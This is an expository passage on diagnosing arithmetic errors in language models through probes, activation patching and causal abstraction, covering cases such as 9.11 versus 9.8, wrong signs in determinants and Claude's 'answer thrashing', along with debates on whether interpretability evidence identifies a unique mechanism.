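A limit of the architecture can explain why a model fails on every sufficiently long problem, but not why it gets one ordinary sum wrong. Suppose a model reads that a theatre sold 36 tickets on Friday and 59 on Saturday, and answers that it sold 85 in total. The model may be unable to carry. It may be able to carry, but another mechanism in it pushed the answer more strongly towards 85. It may have misread 59 as 49, since 36 + 49 is 85. Or it may have given 95 the highest probability, but the software randomly drew 85 instead.

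| Explanation of the answer 85 | Intervention | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't carry | Vary the prompt, add worked examples, suppress possible interference | Sums with a carry still come out wrong |
| It can carry, but something else favours 85 | Suppress the interference without supplying the answer | 95 |
| It took 59 for 49 | Replace the vector at "59" with one from a text that the model reads correctly | 95 |
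| The software drew an unlikely token | Run the model again and take the likeliest token | 95 |

An unlucky draw is the easiest explanation to check, because the model's output probabilities show whether the correct answer, 95, was more likely than the wrong one. If 95 led by only 51% to 49%, the draw triggered the error, but it doesn't explain why the probabilities were so close.

To test for a misreading, the experimenter should take the replacement vector from a text in which 59 comes before 36. Otherwise the vector might already contain the sum.

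Inability is the hardest cause to establish, because trying another prompt or suppressing another component might still produce the right answer. It is more plausible when the intermediate results are missing too, as they largely were in the small transformer that failed to learn multiplication.

### Mistakes that show before the first step

Researchers often look for the source of an error with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. In Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and three colleagues (2024) used probes on a GPT-2-type model they had trained from scratch on synthetic word problems. Each problem lists, in random order, relations between quantities such as the number of backpacks each film studio has, and the model has to find one of the quantities. The arithmetic is modulo 23 to keep it easy. The training solutions calculated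 only the quantities needed for the answer, one per sentence. The model solved about 99% of new problems of the same kind.

One probe predicted, at the end of the question, whether the answer required a given quantity. On a harder set of questions it was right about 90 to 98% of the time, but less than half the time on unneeded quantities that the model went on to calculate anyway. Signs of these mistakes were therefore present before the model wrote anything, which is evidence against sampling as their cause. However, the mistakes only added unnecessary steps to solutions that were still correct.

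For wrong answers, the group looked at the first wrong step, where the model often tried to calculate a quantity before it had the numbers it needed. A probe for whether a quantity was ready to be calculated was right about 99% of the time overall, but only 57 to 77% of the time on these steps. Because the probe was still right on most of these steps, its output usually did not reflect the model's mistake.

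These results are correlations. A confusing problem could cause separate errors in the model and the probe, and an activation can carry information that the model never uses, as the third neuron in the carry detector does. The probe also reads activations that don't exist when the model writes a solution, because the researchers test for a quantity by appending its name to the problem and reading the activations at the end of the name.

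To show what causes wasted steps, an experimenter would first have to find a similar signal at a token the model does process when it solves the problem, such as the last token of the question. She could then change that signal so that it marks an unneeded quantity as needed. If the model calculated that quantity but otherwise wrote the same solution, and a random change of the same size had no effect, the signal would be a cause of wasted steps. The opposite change should remove a wasted step that the model would otherwise have written.

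### The right sum behind a wrong answer

A model may also have information about the right answer when it writes a wrong one. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave sums such as "327+471" to Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and trained probes on its activations at the equals sign. In the last few layers, one probe predicted the first digit of the model's answer about 92% of the time, and another predicted the first digit of the correct sum more than 90% of the time. The model was wrong on half of these sums, so a probe that just copied the model's answer would have scored about 50% on the correct digit.

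The second probe might have been doing the addition itself. To check, Sun and colleagues trained probes at layer 5 to recover the digits of the two numbers, and these were 88 to 100% accurate. Probes for the sum worked well only in much later layers, so having access to the digits doesn't seem to be enough for a probe to add the numbers. The researchers think the probes refine partial, noisy information about the correct sum. If so, the model may not have finished the calculation, and it would be too strong to say that it had the right answer but failed to write it.

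Detectors based on such probes identified errors with over 90% accuracy on plain sums. Without further training, they were about 85% accurate on the steps of word problems. The group then used one detector to prompt corrections. Whenever it flagged a step, the software added a message that the step looked suspicious and had the model redo the calculation. Among 685 steps, the detector flagged 178 wrong ones and 22 right ones. With the best messages, the model corrected 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged.

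The repair is therefore safe but corrects few errors. If most of the errors had come from chance in sampling, redoing the step should have corrected more of them. The errors probably had a more stable cause, although the model may also have copied its first answer, which was still in the text.

*The Validation Gap* (2025) suggests why models overlook errors in written solutions. It identifies attention heads in the lower and middle layers that respond when the numbers in a solution match. Patching a few of these "consistency heads" changed how well the models detected errors. If the same wrong result appears in both the calculation and the conclusion, this check would miss the error because the numbers match.

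Activations can also help to rule out a misreading of the input as the cause. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) compared how widely five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters spread their attention over lists of one repeated word when they miscounted and when they counted correctly. The entropy of the attention weights, which measures this spread, was almost the same in both cases. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, it was 2.17 for wrong counts and 2.13 for correct ones. This is good evidence against a general collapse of attention onto a few copies of the word, but the figures are averages over all layers and could hide a fault in one important head.

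### Repair and compensation

An intervention that corrects an error may compensate for the cause without revealing it. For the model that never carries from the units to the tens, adding ten to every answer would correct all 4,500 sums of numbers below 100 that need this carry. It would also make the other 5,500 wrong, because the model's fault is not a missing constant of ten.

Side effects reveal this compensation, but their absence doesn't prove that a repair addresses the cause. A program that added ten only when the last digits added up to ten or more would correct every wrong sum and break none, but it would do so by supplying the missing ability rather than removing an obstacle to it.

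A repair is better evidence of what caused a mistake if it restores part of the model to its state in successful runs without introducing the answer. It should also leave correct answers unchanged, and making the opposite change in a successful run should produce the same mistake.

### Whether 9.11 is larger than 9.8

Several language models have wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.8. The research organisation Transluce studied this error in 2024 and found that suppressing neurons associated with dates and Bible verses raised accuracy. Both associations fit the error, because 11 September comes after 8 September and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. On this account, the model can compare decimals, but interpreting these numbers as dates or verses replaces or interferes with interpreting them as decimals.

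Suppressing the neurons doesn't add the right answer, so its success favours this account over a missing ability. But because there are only two possible answers, suppression could also help by shifting the model's preference for some unrelated reason. One check is to suppress the same neurons on pairs such as 9.2 and 9.8, where the larger decimal is also the later date. This should make no difference.

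Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, repaired the same error in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in a different way. The model answered wrongly when given a question-and-answer prompt but correctly when given a simpler format. Sandoval copied the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from the successful run into the failing one, and the model answered 9.8. The opposite swap produced the error in the simpler format. The repair didn't work at layer 9 or layer 11, and replacing the whole output of a layer made the model write gibberish.

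This meets more of the conditions for finding a cause than suppression alone, since the swap works in both directions. But the evidence is much weaker than the reported 1,000 successes in 1,000 runs would suggest, because these were repetitions of one prompt at a temperature of zero, which should give the same answer every time. Sandoval also tried four other pairs of numbers. The model failed on only one of them, 10.9 and 10.11, and the repair didn't work there.

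Another result is hard to believe without replication. Any eight of the layer's 16 even-numbered heads were enough for the repair, while the odd-numbered heads never helped. Renumbering the heads along with their matrices would not change the model's behaviour, so there is no obvious reason why training would sort them into odd and even.

Sandoval also reports a misleading correlation. Tokens from the format rather than the question accounted for 76% of layer 10's attention output in the failing format and 59% in the working one, which suggested that they were crowding out the numbers. But setting their share anywhere between 40% and 60% had no effect on the error.

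The transplanted activations came from a run that was about to answer 9.8, so they might have already contained that answer. That seems unlikely as early as layer 10, because the leading answers in the two runs diverged only at layer 25. A direct test would be to transplant activations from a question whose right answer is the second number, such as "7.85 or 7.9?", and see whether the model still chose 9.8, the first number in its own question.

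Both repairs may act on the same chain of causes, in which layer 10 helps activate the neurons for dates and verses. If so, the transplant should make those neurons less active. If the transplant corrects the answer but leaves them just as active, at least one of the repairs is probably compensating for the fault.

### Working out 24 and writing 48

During training, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find the area $S$ of a triangle. It correctly derived $S = 24$ from $-\tfrac{1}{2}S = -12$, then gave the area as 48. It corrected the mistake several times but kept writing 48, including in its final answer. Anthropic describes the case in the model's system card (2026), a report that accompanies a release, and calls the behaviour "answer thrashing".

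The model could evidently do the calculation, and unlucky sampling wouldn't keep producing the same wrong number. The 48 likely came from the training data, which had the wrong answer for this problem, so training had rewarded the model for writing 48. Anthropic offers two pieces of evidence from inside the model that it had memorised this answer. Researchers used an attribution graph to trace the written 48 back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem. They also applied an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in words, to a token in the problem. The oracle's descriptions included "the standard answer is 48".

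This is the clearest example here of an ability that is present but blocked. However, the system card doesn't report an experiment that suppressed the "say 48" feature. If that feature caused the error, suppressing it while the model read the problem should let the model answer 24. The same suppression should do little harm on a different problem where the model correctly calculates 48. If the model couldn't write 48 there either, the suppression would be blocking the number rather than removing a memory of this problem.

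Anthropic revised its diagnosis in the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview (2026). Thrashing also occurred with things like variable names in code, where no wrong answer in the training data had caused it, so memorised sequences in general may be the cause. Thrashing appeared in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% less often than with Opus 4.6, and the model usually recovered.

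### Repairing a wrong sign

The largest of these repair experiments concerns a single wrong plus or minus sign in an otherwise correct solution. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, collected more than 1,500 such errors from five models, on determinants and on integration by parts, a calculus method. A 4×4 determinant is a number computed from a grid of sixteen numbers, usually by alternately adding and subtracting four terms. On one such problem, Qwen-2.5-72B did all the arithmetic correctly but wrote a minus where a plus belonged, and answered 323 instead of 83.

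Researchers replayed each solution up to the sign and used early decoding to see which sign was ahead at each layer. For 70 to 100% of the errors, depending on the model and task, the wrong sign's lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers. The lead of correct signs mostly peaked there too, so the location shows where models write signs, not what makes a sign wrong. In Qwen, two late layers push towards a minus whichever sign is right, and a layer between them pushes back when the model writes a plus. In Llama-3.3-70B, a late layer strengthens whichever sign is already ahead.

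Agarwal and colleagues then found the direction in the residual stream that favours a minus sign and subtracted it at these layers. The table gives the results for determinants when the subtraction was strongest.

| Model | Wrong minus signs changed to plus | Right minus signs changed | Right plus signs changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 39% | 59% | 10% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 34% | 63% | 79% |
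| Phi-4-14B | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 28% | 42% | 0% |

Random directions of the same size changed 1 of 923 signs, so the direction clearly affects which sign a model writes. But in the four models that respond, the intervention changes correct minus signs more often than wrong ones. It makes the models less likely to write a minus, which helps only when the minus is a mistake, just as adding ten helps only when the model has dropped a carry. Repair rates were higher on integration by parts, reaching 81% in Llama, but there the intervention also changed every correct minus sign. The researchers scored only the sign, not the final answer, because full solutions often deteriorated at high doses.

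A failed repair doesn't rule out a cause either. Phi-4's sign errors peaked late more consistently than any other model's, yet the intervention hardly affected them. About 15 layers contribute to the sign, and the wrong sign is usually so far ahead that weakening a few layers isn't enough to correct it.

In an experiment that comes closer to the original cause, the researchers took a late layer's activation just before the wrong sign and replaced it with that layer's average activation from correct solutions. This repaired almost nothing, so the late layers seem to write the sign without containing whatever makes it wrong. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that the mistake is inherited from earlier layers, because early decoding found no trace of it in the models' middle layers. That is weak evidence, since early decoding also failed to show how early the plus sign matters in GPT-NeoX-20B.

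A better search would start with two determinants that differ in one entry, where the model writes the right sign for one and the wrong sign for the other. Swapping activations between the two runs, layer by layer and token by token, could show where the difference first affects the sign. An earlier activation would be a much stronger candidate for the cause if swapping it corrected the wrong sign, swapping it the other way caused the same mistake, and correct minus signs stayed unchanged.

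## Whether the evidence singles out one mechanism

A repair that worked in both directions would show that an activation helps cause a wrong sign, but other explanations of the error might fit the same results. Explanations of addition have the same problem, so they also have to be shown to be the only ones that fit the results.

### What it takes to identify a mechanism

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence and assumptions leave only one possible value for it. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to research on how language models work internally. They ask researchers to specify the estimand (the exact quantity that would answer their question) and the interventions they can use to learn about it. Explanations that researchers can't distinguish using those interventions form an equivalence class. The evidence can at best narrow the explanations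 to one class, so it settles the estimand only if every explanation in that class gives the estimand the same value.

An experimenter who can only choose the digits and read the output can't tell the two-neuron carry detector from the version with doubled input weights and constants and halved output weights. She can establish that the network detects carries, but not how large its input weights are. If she can also read the neurons' activations, she can tell the two apart, because the digits 6 and 9 give activations of 6 and 5 in the original and 12 and 10 in the doubled version. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

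### One claim at three levels

Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence at one level generally isn't enough to answer questions at the next. For example, suppose someone claims that the 28 neurons Feucht and colleagues found in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B are the model's adder.

| Level | Question | Evidence | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
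| Association | Do the neurons' activations vary with the sum? | Recordings from many sums | Whether the model uses them |
| Intervention | Does removing them change the model's answers in general? | Accuracy falls from 95% to 24% | Which particular answers depend on them |
| Counterfactual | The model answered 95 to 36 + 59. Would it have done so without them? | A second run of that prompt with the neurons off | Whether the same holds for other sums |

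An experimenter can run a model with and without a change to some of its neurons, keeping the parameters, prompt and random draws the same, whereas a doctor can't both give and withhold a drug from the same patient at the same moment. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without further supervision, which seems too pessimistic for a single prompt. The experimenter still has to decide whether to set the neurons to zero or to an average, and whether to let backup components respond. The model might answer 85 under one choice and 95 under another, so, as Joshi and colleagues also point out, the counterfactual question has no definite answer until she specifies what stays fixed.

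Even a complete set of such answers wouldn't establish that these 28 neurons are *the* adder. Other neurons might be just as necessary, and more than one description might fit what the 28 compute. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as saying more than the evidence supported. They graded common verbs such as "encodes", so some of the apparent overstatement may be habitual wording.

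### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried every way of deleting neurons and connections, and 85 of the resulting circuits still computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then listed the ways of reading each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations of one network.

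A hypothetical network shows how one neuron can be interpreted in two ways. Its inputs $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, and its first layer computes $h_1 = 2a + b$ and $h_2 = a + 2b$. Later layers add these to get $s$ and output $s - 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-3)$. An output above 1.5 counts as a 1.

| $a$, $b$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
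| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Two readings of the first layer fit every row. If we count each neuron as "on" at 2 or above, $h_1$ represents $a$ and $h_2$ represents $b$, so the later layers do all the computation. If we instead count $h_1$ as on at 1 or above and $h_2$ as on only at 3, $h_1$ represents "at least one input is 1" and $h_2$ represents "both inputs are 1", so the first layer has already done half the computation.

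Swapping activations rules out both readings. If we run the network on (0, 1) but give $h_1$ its value from (1, 0), the first reading predicts the output for two 1s, which is 0. But $s$ is 4 and the output is 2, which counts as a 1. The second reading predicts this case correctly but fails when we run (1, 1) with $h_1$ from (0, 1).

Interventions can therefore rule out explanations that observation can't, but they didn't single out one algorithm in the real XOR network. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that responded to swaps as the algorithms' intermediate values would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

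As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement, because any subnetwork that works counts as a circuit, so adding a harmless connection to one creates another. But this doesn't explain how two different algorithms can both match the network under interventions. The implications for language models are less clear, because they are far larger but also have to use the same parameters for many tasks. The closest evidence comes from a network that Méloux and colleagues trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last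 few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

The search that began with algorithms relies on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple procedure correctly describes a complicated system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the central condition as

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

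Here $L$ is the network, $H$ is the algorithm, $i$ is an intervention on the network and $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the algorithm. The map $\tau$ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The condition holds if intervening on the network and then translating its activations gives the same result as applying the matching intervention to the algorithm.

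Column addition, for example, has a variable for the carry from the units to the tens. If we work out 36 + 59 but use the carry from 32 + 57, which is 0, the algorithm gives 85 instead of 95. If researchers have found the carry in a language model, making the same swap there should also change the model's answer from 95 to 85. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the model gives the same answer as the algorithm.

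Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons, so researchers usually transform the activations before making swaps. Most allow only linear transformations, such as rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible transformation is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task. The proof relies on five assumptions and covers swaps between activations that actual inputs produce.

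| Assumption | Plausibility for language models |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be listed one by one | True of texts |
| Different inputs give different activations at every layer | Almost certain in an untrained transformer with exact arithmetic, and roughly true in practice |
| At every layer, some activation would produce any given output | Can fail in theory, but seems to hold in practice |
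| The algorithm's steps fit into the network in the right order | Likely in a large network |
| The network performs the task | Depends on the network |

Roughly, the proof works because each input produces distinct activations. A sufficiently complicated transformation can therefore identify the input from its activations, supply whatever value the algorithm needs, and, after a swap, produce an activation that leads to the algorithm's answer. Under these assumptions, a model that adds by representing numbers on circles would also match column addition, including the carry.

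In experiments that went further than the theorem, Sutter and colleagues used the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and tested an algorithm that first works out the order of the names. With a non-linear transformation, the algorithm matched Pythia models perfectly even when their parameters were random and they couldn't do the task at all, so the match must have come from the transformation. With a linear transformation, the match was close to perfect only in the fully trained model. Powerful transformations didn't always produce a match, however. On a different task, the match with an algorithm that copies the first input stayed at about 50%, which the researchers attribute to a transformation that was still too weak.

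The perfect matches were also limited, because accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that were absent from the transformation's training data. Geiger and colleagues base their reply on this kind of failure. They accept that a network implements all the matching algorithms in a minimal sense, since each match gives a way to control the network. But they deny that every matching algorithm is a good explanation, because an explanation should predict what the system will do in new cases. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear transformations helped to predict a model's behaviour on altered tasks, such as judging a price in a different currency. By this standard, researchers who found a carry in "36 + 59" should be able to swap it in "thirty-six plus fifty-nine" without fitting a new transformation.

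This defense of causal abstraction depends on an assumption about how networks store information, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a transformation may be. They also cite the number helix as evidence of non-linear storage, while Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a pretrained language model stores non-linearly. Much of this disagreement may be about what "non-linear" means. A linear transformation can isolate the plane that contains the circle of period 10, but there is no single direction in that plane along which values increase steadily with the last digit.

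### A patch that opens a new route

Linear methods can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example with three neurons. For an input $x$, the activations are $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second plus the third, which equals $x$. The output doesn't depend on the first neuron, and the second is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

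We can now patch only the direction in which the first two neurons increase together. An input of 1 gives $(1, 0, 1)$ and an input of 5 gives $(5, 0, 5)$. Patching from the second run into the first adds 2 to each of the first two neurons, which gives $(3, 2, 1)$ and an output of 5. This is the effect we would expect if this direction carried the input, although the network normally uses only the third neuron. The patch works because the first neuron differs between the two runs, and patching this direction also changes the second neuron, which can affect the output but normally doesn't.

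Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, again with Mary and John. They used training to find a direction in one MLP that controls which name the model scores higher. Patching this direction lowered the right name's lead by 46.7%, although patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, the effect shrank to 13.5%. Patching a direction they found in the residual stream lowered the lead by 140.7%, enough to put the wrong name ahead, and still lowered it by 127.5% under a corresponding check.

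Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this definition. They attribute the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the three-neuron network, where rotating the coordinates can make the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, so the distinction has a firmer basis there.

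For arithmetic, directions found inside MLPs need the most caution. Feucht and colleagues tested individual neurons by removing them, and searched for the result of a sum in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues consider less prone to the problem.

### How much a circuit depends on the method

A circuit for addition should contain mostly the same parts from one sum to the next, and differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested both properties in five models on six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of parts with the largest estimated effect on the answer. The task's circuit consisted of the parts selected in at least half of the examples.

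They measured consistency as the share of an example's selected parts that belonged to the task's circuit. They measured specificity as the damage from removing that circuit minus the average damage from removing the other five tasks' circuits. They ran everything with EAP-IG and again with RelP, another fast method of estimating effects.

| Parts | Method | Consistency (median) | Specificity (percentage points) |
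|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Single MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Single MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits made of large parts were stable but hardly specific to their tasks, while circuits made of neurons were specific but not stable. Addition was a partial exception. When Li and Subramani removed only the large parts that were in the addition circuit but not in the comparison circuit, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

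Models may have a mechanism for addition even though their neurons have low consistency. A bag of heuristics would produce low consistency, since a neuron for results between 150 and 180 wouldn't contribute to 36 + 59. But neurons were inconsistent on most of the other tasks as well, so their inconsistency on addition is at best weak evidence for heuristics. A whole MLP contains thousands of neurons and probably serves many tasks, which would explain the low specificity of large parts.

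The comparison between methods is more troubling because, for circuits of large parts, the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of parts they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of only 0.23 on the same task, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Anyone who claims to have found "the addition circuit" therefore needs to specify the method and the size of the parts.

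### Assumptions that papers leave out

Any claim to have found a mechanism by patching depends on assumptions, such as that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway and that the circuit includes every important pathway. Lin and Liu (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, checked whether researchers state these assumptions. In the larger of their two audits, none of the 30 papers had a section on identification assumptions, and between 19 and 26, depending on the coding rule, treated a good score on some test as if it established the causal claim.

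The zero is less striking than it sounds because the two coders worked from titles, abstracts and metadata, which wouldn't normally reveal a section in the body of a paper. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A smaller audit is better evidence on this point because one coder also searched the main text of ten papers. The coder found no such section either, but six of the ten papers discussed some assumptions. Lin and Liu chose both samples by hand, so the figures don't show how common the omission is in the field.

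Their remedy comes from economics, where authors are expected to state the assumptions behind a causal conclusion. A paper on addition would list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if one were false.

### Whether a unique answer is necessary

One response is that the surviving explanations may agree on everything important. Networks that use the Clock algorithm and those that use the Pizza algorithm both add on circles, and someone who wants to know whether a model carries digits can ignore the difference. Joshi and colleagues' framework allows for this, since an estimand can be identifiable even when the full mechanism isn't. But anyone who argues this way can't claim to have found the algorithm, and has to show that the explanations share more than the behaviour they were meant to explain. It isn't enough, for example, that all 45,543 explanations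 of the XOR network agree that it computes XOR, because any explanation of that network has to say so.

Williams and colleagues hold a related view, that different aims call for different levels of description. This is convincing when one account describes neurons and another describes a procedure. It doesn't explain away Méloux and colleagues' result, because they held the aim and the type of explanation fixed and still found rival explanations.

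Others care mainly about prediction and control. If an account of addition predicts a model's mistakes and lets engineers correct them, they may not mind that another account would do as well. Méloux and colleagues take this position seriously, and it seems right for many practical purposes. Its defenders concede that their account may misdescribe the mechanism. They still have to consider some rival accounts, because two accounts that make the same predictions for sums below 100 may make different ones for longer numbers or for the effects of further training. As Joshi and colleagues argue, success on the tested cases supports a prediction about other cases only if we can rule out accounts that would succeed on the tested cases but fail on the others.

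A third proposal is to train models so that most of their weights are zero, which would leave fewer circuits to choose from. Méloux and colleagues' results give this some indirect support, since smaller networks had far fewer explanations. But even with two neurons per hidden layer, the median was 38, and no network of any size had exactly one explanation when the search began with circuits. Even if sparse training worked, ordinary models may stay ambiguous. A sparse model that adds by carrying would be evidence that carrying can be learned, but a dense model trained on the same text might still add by representing numbers on circles, so researchers would have to test it separately.
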